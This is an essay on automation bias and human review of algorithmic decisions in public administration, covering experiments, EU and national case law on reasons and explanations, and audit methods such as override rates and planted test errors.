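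All this is good evidence that officials can weigh advice against other information if they have it and understand its importance. It is weaker evidence that they would weigh what the affected party says, because the family doesn't attend the morning meeting. An investigator talks to the families the team selects, but the others often never learn that anyone reported them. The same habits could help a benefits official use a claimant's letter, if the official receives it and has time to discuss it or think about it.

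### Which remedies work

Researchers have tested quite a few ways to make people check advice more carefully, though rarely with public officials.

One approach is for officials to read the file and write down a provisional result before they see the program's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs of this general kind, including one in which people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion. In their online experiment with 199 participants, people using these designs relied less on wrong advice than people who received ordinary explanations, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The task concerned nutrition, so the experiment is only weak evidence of what officials would do. People may also defend what they have written down. An official who has recorded "undeclared income" may become harder to persuade, much as the police officers trusted advice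 that agreed with them. Officials should therefore read the party's letter before recording anything. The main practical objection is that recording a judgment first takes nearly as long as deciding without the program.

Selten and colleagues found that explaining a recommendation did not affect police officers' trust in it. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment could see how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, including the minus signs next to "female" and "Italian", and they still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* reports a better result for explanations about fairness. An explanation may help when it points to a particular fault and do little when it only describes how the system reached its answer.

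Gaudeul and colleagues warned the professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These professionals still followed its advice no less than the others followed the fair AI's. Gosciak and colleagues consider the earlier evidence for warnings limited, and caution that a warning may also make people distrust correct advice.

This matters for the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, fear that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. They argue that the Act should be read as requiring measures that reduce the bias, although pushing too hard could make officials discount good advice. Judging by the experiments, an on-screen notice that the system can make mistakes will probably have little effect.

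In 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment in which people monitored automated aids in simulated flights. Training about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but it did not help them notice problems that the automation had failed to flag. A trained benefits official might therefore question a mistaken refusal and still not notice that the program had left out an allowance.

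Newer evidence on training is harder to interpret. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training and access to a language-model assistant. Judges who got both access and training on that tool were more likely to adopt it and used it more. But a course that gets officials to use a system may not help them notice its mistakes, so an authority could easily mistake greater use for success.

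*Accountability.* In another of Skitka's flight experiments, also from 2000, people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But what people answer for matters, and the Polish job centre clerks had to justify only their departures from the software.

Skitka's team found that two people monitoring the automation together made as many of these mistakes as one person alone. Grimon and Mills, however, report that the score improved equity more in larger teams. They didn't assign team sizes at random, so something else about those teams could explain it. One likely reason for the different results is that the social workers discussed each case, with one looking up records while another took notes. A second official who sees only the proposed refusal and a colleague's initials would have less to contribute.

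The most encouraging results come from holding reviewers accountable for accuracy and having them decide before they see the advice. The best evidence for both measures, however, comes from flight simulators and a nutrition task, and there is little direct evidence that either works for officials deciding cases.

### Improve the review

Scholars who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what governments should do. One option is to keep the human reviewer and improve the review. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends clear guidance on when to override, data for decision-makers on their own performance and biases, and continuous monitoring of outcomes. It also recommends that organisations take responsibility for fairness instead of leaving it to the individual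 reviewer.

The child protection studies show that human review can work, but having five social workers discuss a family is expensive. An authority that buys a program to cut staff costs is unlikely to pay for that on a housing benefit claim, and the cheap improvements, such as warnings, have the weakest results. Supporters of better review should therefore say how many minutes it needs per file and whether the program is still worth having at that cost.

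### Prove that oversight works, or do without the system

Green's proposal that agencies show in advance that their oversight works would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that couldn't show this could not cite its reviewers to justify using the system. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, similarly concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

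The experiments strongly support the demand for local testing, because an authority cannot infer from published studies how its own staff will handle algorithmic advice. Reviewers improved on the score in one child protection agency, largely disregarded it in another, and passed on discrimination in the hiring experiment.

If the agency abandons the system after a failed test, officials go back to deciding alone, and they make mistakes too. The unaided caseworkers in Los Angeles got about half the questions wrong, and without the score the social workers investigated low-risk Black children at higher rates. Green's test would be fairer if it compared officials alone, the system alone and the two together.

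A test of human review also needs a definition of success. The Los Angeles caseworkers gained 27 points on average with the best chatbots, and an agency could report this as proof that human review works without mentioning that wrong suggestions cut accuracy on easy questions by more than half. A useful test would count mistakes caused by the advice separately from those people would have made anyway.

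### Compare the machine with the official it replaces

Aziz Huq, an American constitutional lawyer, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers several justifications, including accuracy and the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and concludes that none supports such a right in general. He prefers a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would take account of due process, privacy and discrimination.

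Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that software should be compared with real officials rather than an ideal one. Real officials get tired, forget things, and have prejudices they may not be aware of, and groups of officials have problems of their own. Coglianese and Lai want governments to decide case by case whether a system would demonstrably improve on current practice.

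A fair amount of evidence suggests that people who review algorithmic advice can do worse than if they had simply followed it. Green and Chen's participants predicted less accurately than the score they were shown. Recruiters and bankers would have earned more by following the AI's advice, and caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot lost about 20 points of accuracy by second-guessing it. As AI systems improve, a reviewer who departs from their advice more or less at random will do more harm.

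*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) also reports gains from algorithmic recommendations. Swiss migration authorities randomly chose whether a refugee case got an algorithm's recommended canton or the usual recommendation, which was a canton picked at random within the quotas. The algorithm, which aimed to maximise employment, did better than the random choice. The trial did not test whether it would also do better than an official who has talked to the refugee about where her relatives live and what work she can do.

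Grimon and Mills provide the best evidence against removing people. They estimate that teams with the score do better than the score alone, partly because the teams knew things that weren't in the data. Officials usually have such information too when a party has written to them. If the benefits office measured its program's accuracy against its own records, in which the €1,800 counts as income, it would treat the refusal as correct.

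An authority could reduce this problem without giving every case to a person, by having officials read only the files in which a party disputes something, or by using a language model that reads the letter and recalculates. Huq, like Coglianese and Lai, can reasonably argue that a program that takes the loan into account treats the claimant better than an official who never opens her letter. This argument is persuasive when the official only signs.

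It is less persuasive on the reason for hearing people that doesn't depend on accuracy. Two offices might each get 97 out of 100 decisions right, even though nobody in the first considers claimants' letters while officials in the second read them and answer the points they raise. The offices perform equally well on any of the measures in these experiments. But a correctly refused claimant gets an answer to her argument only from the second. If the authority owed her that answer, higher accuracy in the first office wouldn't make up for not giving it.

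People tend to see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, and found that having a person review the machine's recommendation and keep the final say could close that gap. However, the participants were judging a procedure in which a human really did review the recommendation. Someone who receives a signed refusal usually can't tell whether that happened, so an authority could gain the same trust by having an official sign without looking at the case.

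## Giving reasons and contesting a decision that was only signed

Someone who receives a signed refusal can't see what the official did before signing, but she can read the authority's statement of reasons. If she sent a letter and the statement would read the same had she not sent it, she has initial evidence that nobody considered the letter.

### Reasons that answer the party

Authorities don't have to discuss everything a party writes. The EU courts require them to state the decisive facts and legal considerations, and English courts expect them to state their conclusions on the main disputed issues. De Bellis points out in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* that the UK has no general duty to give reasons. When fairness does require reasons, they must be "proper, adequate and intelligible".

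The reasons should name each of the party's points that would change the result if accepted, and explain why the official accepted or rejected it. They should also describe what the program did, because otherwise the party may attack the official's judgment when the mistake is in the data. According to De Bellis, French law lets anyone affected by an individual decision made using an algorithm ask how far the authority relied on it, which criteria it applied and how it weighted them.

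Below are two versions of the refusal in the benefit case. Both assume that the claimant made the five points described earlier, and that the €500 rule is part of the benefit regulations themselves, so the refusal is correct. The deficient version could go to anyone:

> We reviewed your claim and all available information, including any comments you submitted. We found that your income exceeds the applicable limit, so we refuse your claim for housing benefit.

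An adequate version might take the official ten minutes longer:

> I refuse your claim for housing benefit for February. Our program compared your bank statements with the income rules and proposed this refusal on 10 March, but it had no information about loans. Your bank record arrived on 13 March, and I read it and your letter before deciding. I used your new rent of €690. The employment register still lists your café job, but your statements show no wages since December, so I removed them from the calculation. Your bank record shows that you sent your brother €1,800 last year, and I accept that the €1,800 he paid you was a loan repayment. You argue that a repaid loan is not income, but Regulation 12 counts every deposit above €500 as income unless it comes from your own savings account. It has no exception for repaid loans, and I have no power to make one. With €900 in other payments,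 your income was €2,700, which is above the €2,000 limit. Without the €1,800 deposit, you would have qualified. You can object by 14 April and send new evidence.

The second letter also refuses the claim, but it gives her something to contest. She could argue that regulation 12 was never meant to cover money that was hers all along, without having to prove the loan again. A court can also check parts of the letter, since the access log should show that the official opened the bank record on or after 13 March. The first letter's reference to "any comments you submitted" would be true even if she had submitted none.

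### Ms Tramp's kiosk

Vague reasons do more damage when the authority has discretion, because the party can't work out the grounds from the rules. In Conticelli's hypothetical kiosk case, Ms Tramp asks a local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps. An AI program assesses the area's population density, traffic and socio-economic conditions, and her personal, economic and professional circumstances, and produces an opinion against her. The authority repeats the opinion and refuses the licence as contrary to the public interest. It also refuses to let her see the program, and she challenges both refusals in court.

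Her complaint about the reasons is the stronger of the two. "Contrary to the public interest" only restates the legal standard. The program may have calculated that the street has enough kiosks, that traffic makes the site dangerous, or that she is likely to go bankrupt. She might have a good answer to any of these, but she doesn't know which one led to the decision.

In Austria, the authority would have to explain clearly to the applicant which factors led it to refuse her licence. If it didn't, she could turn to the administrative court. According to *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026), the court must assess her case independently and give adequate reasons of its own, whether or not the authority used an algorithm.

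The national answers differ more on access to the program's source code.

| Country | Could she see the source code? | Limits and alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | Perhaps not, since adequate reasons may not require it | The court can request the code from the authority, unless official secrecy protects it |
| China | Possibly, after a balancing exercise | State secrets may protect a public program. For a private one, the court weighs trade secrets against the public interest and can order disclosure |
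| Estonia | Probably, because the government would be likely to publish such a program as open source | Depends on the program being in a public repository |
| Italy | Yes, if she has a direct and concrete legal interest | Commercial confidentiality comes second. If access is too difficult, the authority must explain the process in another way |
| United States | Usually not if a private firm wrote it, more likely if the government did | Courts have made narrow exceptions for private programs |

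The Austrian limit may already be out of date, because a freedom of information law replaced the constitutional rule on official secrecy in September 2025. Sweden, which is not in the table, has gone further than most countries. The town of Trelleborg automated decisions on social assistance, and a journalist asked for the code. Biber (2024) recounts in *Between Humans and Machines* that the town called the code a trade secret, but an administrative court of appeal ruled that it was a public document.

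Source code is very useful to journalists and researchers, but it would probably help Ms Tramp less than she expects. If the program uses machine learning, most of what determines its output is in the trained model rather than the source code. Even a complete copy of the program would not show her why the local authority accepted that output. Conticelli finds that countries which restrict access to code tend to require an understandable explanation of the system's logic instead, which is more useful to most applicants.

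Secrecy is a more serious problem if the authority doesn't know the grounds for the opinion either, because it then can't give adequate reasons even if it wants to. Conticelli leaves open whether a court could annul the refusal without ordering disclosure. A court should be able to, because an authority that can't explain why it used its discretion against someone hasn't justified doing so, and the court can see that without reading the code.

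### What Dun & Bradstreet requires

Data protection law gives some people a separate right to an explanation of the system. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a private company but interprets a provision that also binds public authorities. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

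She won a final judgment in Austria in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already told her enough. The next court appointed an expert to work out what the agency still had to tell her. According to the expert, this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

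The CJEU, by contrast, held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person subject to a fully automated decision a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. In the benefit case, an explanation of this kind would be "Without the deposit, you would have qualified."

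The word "actually" matters because the agency's account didn't match the result. The Court required the agency to explain how it had arrived at the real assessment. A benefits office that publishes a general description of its program would likewise have to explain any difference between that description and how the program handled a particular claim.

Trade secrets don't automatically defeat the right to an explanation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR rules out a national law, such as the one Austria had, that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

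Ms Tramp could use this right if the local authority nearly always follows the program's opinion, because under *SCHUFA* the opinion may then itself be the automated decision. But the right has two important gaps for someone whose letter nobody read. It applies only to fully automated decisions, so the authority can deny that it applies by pointing to the official. It also covers only how the system used the person's data, so a benefits office could fully explain its treatment of the €1,800 without answering the claimant's argument that a repaid loan isn't income.

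### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 fills part of the first gap, because it also applies when an official made the decision. Someone who considers that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the authority to give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the authority based on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

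The list doesn't include kiosk licences, so Ms Tramp probably couldn't rely on Article 86. It does include decisions on essential public benefits, so the housing benefit claimant could use Article 86 against a machine-learning fraud score, though probably not against the €500 rule.

De Bellis identifies another gap, using a hypothetical tax program that issues a demand and a penalty for fraud. De Bellis concludes that Article 86 would not apply to the program because the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. However, that exemption is in the entry on credit scoring, and benefits have a separate entry. A fraud score that leads an office to stop someone's housing benefit should therefore still fall under Article 86, although an authority may well argue otherwise.

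It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Under the amended timetable, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk are postponed to December 2027, so an authority could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. The party has the better argument. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, justifies it by the late preparation of technical standards and of national enforcement arrangements, and an authority needs neither to tell someone what part a program played in refusing them.

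### Reasons that a machine wrote

A language model could have written the adequate refusal letter, including the sentence in which the official claims to have read the claimant's letter. Detailed reasons used to be fairly good evidence that someone had thought about a case, because writing them took effort, but they are weaker evidence now.

*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an essay on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes how two kinds of AI could work together. A predictive system finds the past cases most like the new one and recommends the same result. A generative system then drafts reasons, and an overworked official approves the result and the reasons. The essay cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who has defended some rubber-stamping as a way to get decent decisions without too much time or expense. This defence has some merit, because a party who now receives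 two lines of boilerplate would often be better off with a machine-drafted letter that addresses her points, and she might notice a mistake in it that she could correct on appeal.

The reasons given may have nothing to do with why the authority refused. Suppose a high fraud score led to the refusal, and the language model then found regulation 12 and wrote a convincing paragraph about deposits. The claimant would spend her appeal arguing about regulation 12. Even if she won, she would still have the high fraud score when she applied again.

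In a 2020 ruling on a Dutch welfare fraud system, the Hague District Court quoted an official advisory opinion on this problem. According to Biber, the opinion said that an algorithm may predict the outcome of a court case fairly accurately without considering the merits of the case, and so can't justify its prediction in law. This is truer of a fraud score than of a current language model, which can construct a legal argument from the file. But a good argument for refusing a claim doesn't show that the official refused it for that reason.

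AUSPUBLAW considers whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate. Even if it is, officials need not write every word themselves. Ministers have long signed letters that civil servants drafted, and the 1936 *Morgan* judgment let subordinates sift and analyse the evidence. But the official must have reached the conclusions in the letter herself. An official who has read the file, decided to reject the argument about loans, and asked a model to put that decision into clear language has given her own reasons.

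Researchers based in Denmark have proposed a way to use machine drafts without lowering the standard of explanation. They distinguish a legal explanation, which connects the facts to the law, from a causal one, which describes how the decision came about. They see no more reason to demand an account of an algorithm's mathematics than to ask a caseworker which neurons were involved in refusing an application. In one of their examples, a parent claims compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the authority refuses because the illness isn't "serious", the parent needs to know what that word means in the statute and why the child's illness doesn't qualify.

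In the proposed "administrative Turing test", a person and an algorithm each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, chooses the more convincing one and finalises it. The final decision becomes training data for the algorithm. In a proposed version that takes less work, the authority randomly divides its cases between human and machine drafting, and a senior official finalises all of them. Either way, the algorithm keeps learning from decisions that people drafted, so its drafts can follow changes in practice, such as when a new diagnosis begins to count as serious.

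The comparison is a good test of whether the machine's drafts are as persuasive as a caseworker's. However, a senior official who sees only the two drafts can't tell whether either one deals with everything the party wrote. The official could easily prefer a fluent draft that leaves out the loan to a clumsy one that discusses it. The official should therefore read the party's submission first and reject any draft that omits a point that matters. The analogy with neurons also has a limit, because Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful. If a fraud score led to the refusal, an explanation that doesn't mention it is inadequate even as a legal explanation. The full test also needs two drafts for every case, so an authority that wants to save time will probably run it only on a sample.

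### Proving that the official only signed

A party who alleges that nobody considered her case has to overcome a presumption that officials do their work properly. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1926 that courts should presume this unless there is clear evidence to the contrary, and other legal systems have similar presumptions. The signature also helps the authority. In Austria, for example, the officeholder or a representative must approve and sign formal decisions in individual cases (Zußner, 2026, *Austria*). A signature shows that the authority met this requirement, but not how long the signer looked at the file.

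American law also restricts the most obvious way to find out how an official reached a decision, which is to ask. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the dispute over the Kansas City stockyards reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time. The trial court had let the firms' lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Courts don't question judges about how they reached their judgments, and he thought administrators deserved the same respect.

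This rule is sensible because senior officials would otherwise spend much of their time giving evidence, and few people can reliably reconstruct their thinking months later. But it makes it very hard to enforce the 1936 principle that "the one who decides must hear." The firms had been able to allege that the Secretary read nothing, but after 1941 a party in their position would usually have to prove it without questioning him.

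The Supreme Court allowed limited questioning of officials in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). If officials made no formal findings when they decided, a court may have to question them to learn what they did. If they did make findings, a party must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before they can be questioned. A formal statement of reasons therefore protects officials from questioning, and a language model can now produce one in seconds. Courts designed this exception when an authority that hadn't thought about a case was unlikely to have detailed findings on file.

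The 1941 rule protects officials' thoughts, which leaves a good deal of evidence about what they did. In the student visa litigation, Judge Reyes learned how many people had checked the records and how long they took. A party can ask for similar evidence about her own file:

- the times at which anyone opened her submission, the program's draft and the final decision
- the draft itself, and any changes the official made to it
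- the instructions that told officials what to do with the program's output
- anonymised decisions from the same day, to see whether other people received the same paragraphs

An American court may confine the case to the record that the authority compiled, so the party may have to argue that the logs belong in it. EU data protection law offers another way to get some of this information. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people are entitled to know when and why someone consulted their personal data. They can learn who did so only if they need the name to exercise their rights effectively, and the court must take the employee's rights into account. The benefit claimant could therefore ask when anyone at the office opened her letter. In judicial review, British authorities also have a duty of candour and must explain fully and accurately how they made the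 decision.

If the log shows that nobody opened the letter before the refusal, the sentence about considering "any comments you submitted" is false, and the claimant has the clear evidence she needs to show it. A record that someone opened the letter is less conclusive, because they may have looked at it for only two seconds.

An authority shouldn't benefit from having kept no log. Ferrari Zumbini counts traceability, along with human oversight, among the standards emerging for automated decisions. The Uber ruling and the Italian judgments on teacher transfers already required the organisation to prove what the party couldn't see. These cases offer European parties a better starting point than the American presumption, though the Uber ruling depended on data protection law and the Italian courts were mainly concerned with how the algorithm worked.

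Courts should also be wary of explanations that appear only after a challenge. In *Ermakov* (1995), an English homelessness case, a council officer's statement to the court gave a different reason from the decision letter, and the Court of Appeal refused to let the council replace its original reasons. The same caution would be sensible if an authority answers a claimant's argument for the first time in its defence, especially since software can now write the missing analysis.

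A party may not need to prove what the official did if the decision lacks evidence. De Bellis analyses a hypothetical tax notice whose recipient had the same income and tax payments as the previous year. The authority's only stated reason was that an algorithm had flagged possible fraud. Courts in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands would annul the notice for lack of reasons, while German and Estonian courts would focus on whether the authority could prove its claim. It is usually worth arguing both that the reasons are inadequate and that the evidence is missing. An authority can correct inadequate reasons by explaining the same result in a better letter, but if it has no evidence of fraud, it has to find some.

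### Whether the authority knew enough to rely on the program

In English law, a person can also argue that the authority failed to take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needed for the decision. This argument doesn't depend on what the official was thinking. The duty comes from *Tameside* (1976), in which a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and the Education Secretary ordered it to continue with an approved plan for comprehensive schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them, and the House of Lords held that his order was unlawful.

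Samiul Huq (not the Aziz Huq discussed earlier) applies this duty to AI advice in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026). He argues that if a system materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry includes finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as establishing the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. This would help people who get no specific safeguards from Article 22C because the decisions about them involved enough human participation to fall outside it.

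In the benefit case, the office would have to ask whether the claimant's letter explained the deposit and whether the program can tell a loan repayment from wages. If officials knew that it couldn't and relied on it anyway, the claimant could argue that they lacked information essential to the decision, without having to prove that the official skipped her letter. The office could test the program once, tell officials what it misses, and repeat the test when the software changes, so it wouldn't need to investigate the program again for every claim.

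The closest judicial support is *Bridges* (2020), which concerned a different duty. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty by failing to check properly whether their facial recognition software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The court understood why, but held that the confidentiality didn't release the police from a duty they couldn't delegate.

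The main weakness of the *Tameside* argument is the standard of review. As Huq explains, it is primarily for the authority to decide what to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further checks would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision.

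Their disagreement would matter in an ordinary benefits case. If the supplier reports that its program is right 95% of the time, an office that accepted this figure might well satisfy a rationality test. A court applying closer scrutiny could ask whether the program is as accurate for people who receive money from relatives. Craig's approach would protect the claimant better, since the people for whom a program works badly may be too few to lower its average accuracy much.

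Huq also cites *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that an authority with wider discretion has a greater need for the relevant information. The Home Office had refused people permission to settle because they had declared different incomes for immigration and tax purposes, which it treated as a sign of dishonesty. The court held that the Home Office had to tell them of this suspicion and consider their explanations before deciding.

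### When a missing hearing doesn't annul the decision

Even a party who proves that nobody heard her may lose, because many courts won't annul a decision if a proper procedure would have led to the same result. Under EU law, a breach of the right to be heard leads to annulment only if the outcome might otherwise have been different. The CJEU applied this test in *M. G. and N. R.* (2013), in which the Dutch authorities had extended two migrants' detention without hearing them properly. The breach didn't automatically entitle them to release, and the national court had to consider whether it had kept them from making arguments that could have changed the result.

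This test is fairly generous to the person or company challenging the decision. In *Foshan Shunde* (2009), a trade case, the CJEU held that a company had to show only that a different decision couldn't be entirely ruled out, not that the decision would have been different. The rule in England and Wales is stricter. Since 2015, courts there have normally had to refuse a remedy if the outcome was "highly likely" to have been substantially the same, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one.

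Under Article 21-octies of Italy's Law 241/1990, a court won't annul a decision for a procedural error if the law left the authority no choice and the content plainly couldn't have been different. If the authority failed to notify the party that it had opened a procedure, it can save even a discretionary decision by proving that the result would have been the same. Since 2020, however, it can't use this second defence if it failed to send an applicant its grounds before refusing. Ms Tramp could therefore get a discretionary refusal annulled in Italy for that failure, but someone refused under a strict income limit might not, because the first defence would still be available.

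Courts have a sensible reason for such rules, since annulling a refusal that the authority is legally required to repeat costs money and delays the same outcome by several months. Hearing the party in court can also show whether she had anything to say.

But these rules weaken participation most where the law is rigid, which is also where authorities are most likely to automate. An authority that expects the courts to excuse a missing hearing has little reason to build one into its software. Some of the people who were not heard will also have had explanations that would have changed the result, and most of them will never sue.

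A court can limit the damage by checking where the rigidity comes from. If Parliament decided that every deposit counts as income, the office had no choice. If the office's managers chose the €500 threshold when they configured the program, the decision may only look rigid, and the claimant could have persuaded an official to depart from the threshold. Rerunning the program with the same data proves nothing in either case, since it will produce the same refusal. The court should ask what the lawful result would be with the claimant's evidence included.

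A person who had no winning argument was still owed an answer. A court could let the refusal stand but declare that the authority breached her rights, or order it to pay her legal costs. Either remedy would give her some recognition of the wrong and give the authority a reason to read letters like hers in future.

### The French rule on appeals

France accepts full automation for the first decision but requires a person on appeal. A 2018 law allows authorities to make individual decisions solely by algorithm, and the Constitutional Council upheld it on 12 June 2018 in decision 2018-765 DC, relying on several safeguards. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If explaining them would reveal protected secrets, such as those concerning national security, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. The algorithm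 may not use sensitive data, such as health records. The authority may not decide an administrative appeal solely by algorithm.

The Council also required the authority to understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm processed a person's case. Authorities therefore can't base a decision solely on a system that revises its own rules without their control and approval.

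The rule on appeals is useful because it assigns officials to the cases where people dispute the result. The benefit claimant could explain the loan to an official who must do more than rerun the program. The rule has the usual drawbacks of a later hearing. It also doesn't specify how thoroughly the official must consider the appeal, so an official who only confirms the earlier output might appear to comply.

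An authority can avoid considering an appeal even more easily by not answering it, because French law generally treats two months of silence as a rejection. The appeal is then rejected without either an algorithm or an official having decided it. If the authority would have had to give reasons for an explicit rejection, the person can ask for them within the time limit for going to court, and the authority then has a month to reply. The request is worth making because the silent rejection becomes unlawful if the authority still gives no reasons.

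## Measuring whether the official's review is real

A claimant who goes to court can at best show that an official ignored her letter, but an auditor with access to thousands of files can estimate how many of a program's mistakes officials correct and how often a party's submission changes the result. The auditor might work for the authority itself, a regulator or a national audit office. The benefits office figures in this section are invented to illustrate the methods.

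An auditor learns little by asking authorities whether they review outputs. In the survey of AI adopters that the ICO cites, only 2% reported having no oversight, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that declaring oversight doesn't prove it exists.

### The override rate and its ceiling

The override rate is usually the easiest figure to get. Suppose the benefits office's program produces 10,000 outputs and officials change 60 of them, or 0.6%, the figure often given for the Polish job centres. If 500 outputs (5%) are wrong, officials corrected at most 60 of the 500 mistakes, even if every change they made was right. That is 12%. In general, if officials change a share *o* of outputs and a share *e* are wrong:

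share of errors corrected ≤ *o* ÷ *e*

(If *o* is larger than *e*, the ceiling is simply 100%.)

Now suppose that only 60 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, the same override rate of 0.6% could mean that officials found every mistake, or that they changed 60 correct outputs and missed all the wrong ones.

The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure doesn't show what share of the system's errors the officers corrected. They could have corrected all of them if 5% of the assessments were wrong, but at most a quarter if 20% were wrong.

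A high override rate doesn't prove a good review either, as the experiment with recruiters and bankers showed. Officials may override the program often because it is bad. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That conclusion is reasonable for an office with thousands of files, but too harsh on one official with a short record. If 0.6% of outputs are wrong, an official who has handled 100 files has about a 55% chance of having received no wrong ones.

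### Finding out how often the program is wrong

An override rate therefore means little without an estimate of the program's errors. The auditor can get one by having experienced officials decide a random sample of cases again:

1. Draw the sample from all outputs, including approvals and refusals that nobody disputed.
2. Remove the program's output and the original official's decision from each file, but leave in everything the party sent.
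3. Have two officials decide each case separately, with permission to contact the party or obtain missing records.
4. Let a third official settle any disagreements.
5. Compare the results with what the program first produced.

The permission in step 3 matters because the Michigan investigators had only quarterly wage totals, and anyone re-deciding those cases from the same totals would have repeated the mistake. In step 5, the auditor has to use the program's original output because the office's final decisions no longer contain the mistakes that officials corrected. If the law leaves discretion, careful officials can reach different lawful results, so the auditor should count an output as wrong only if it falls outside the range of lawful results.

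Suppose the sample contains 400 files and the program got 20 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. If officials overrode 0.6% of decisions, they corrected at most about 8% to 18% of the mistakes. The auditor needs a larger sample when the program makes fewer mistakes. With only 2 errors in 400 files, the interval would run from about 0.1% to 1.8%, and the maximum share of mistakes corrected could be anywhere from about 33% to 100%.

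The auditor should also have the 60 overridden cases decided again. If 45 of the overrides were right and 500 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, officials corrected 9% of the wrong outputs. The other 15 overrides replaced a correct output with a wrong one, or one wrong output with another.

The EDPS checklist gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs. The number of files sampled matters more than the percentage, because 10% of 1,000 decisions is too few to measure a low error rate and 10% of a million is far more than anyone could decide again. Sampling also comes too late for the people affected, as the EDPS notes, and it can miss errors concentrated in a small group. The office should correct the wrong decisions it finds and search the remaining files for the same fault.

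### Planting errors

With an error rate of 5%, a sample of 400 files contains only about 20 mistakes, too few to show which kinds officials miss. An auditor can study more mistakes by giving officials files with known errors. Similarly, Threat Image Projection software adds fictional threats to security screeners' X-ray images at unpredictable moments and shows the screeners at once whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends such exercises partly because people pay less attention when a system rarely fails.

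Another, more basic reason for planting errors is that when an official accepts a correct output, a careful review and a careless one have the same result. Baum and Laux argue that someone who watches a system and rightly leaves it alone still contributes something, because they would have stopped a defective output. Planted errors test whether the official would have stopped it.

Suppose officials at the benefits office review 360 test files, of which 60 contain a known error.

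| Test files | Officials changed the output | Officials accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 with a wrong output | 18 | 42 |
| 300 with a correct output | 9 | 291 |

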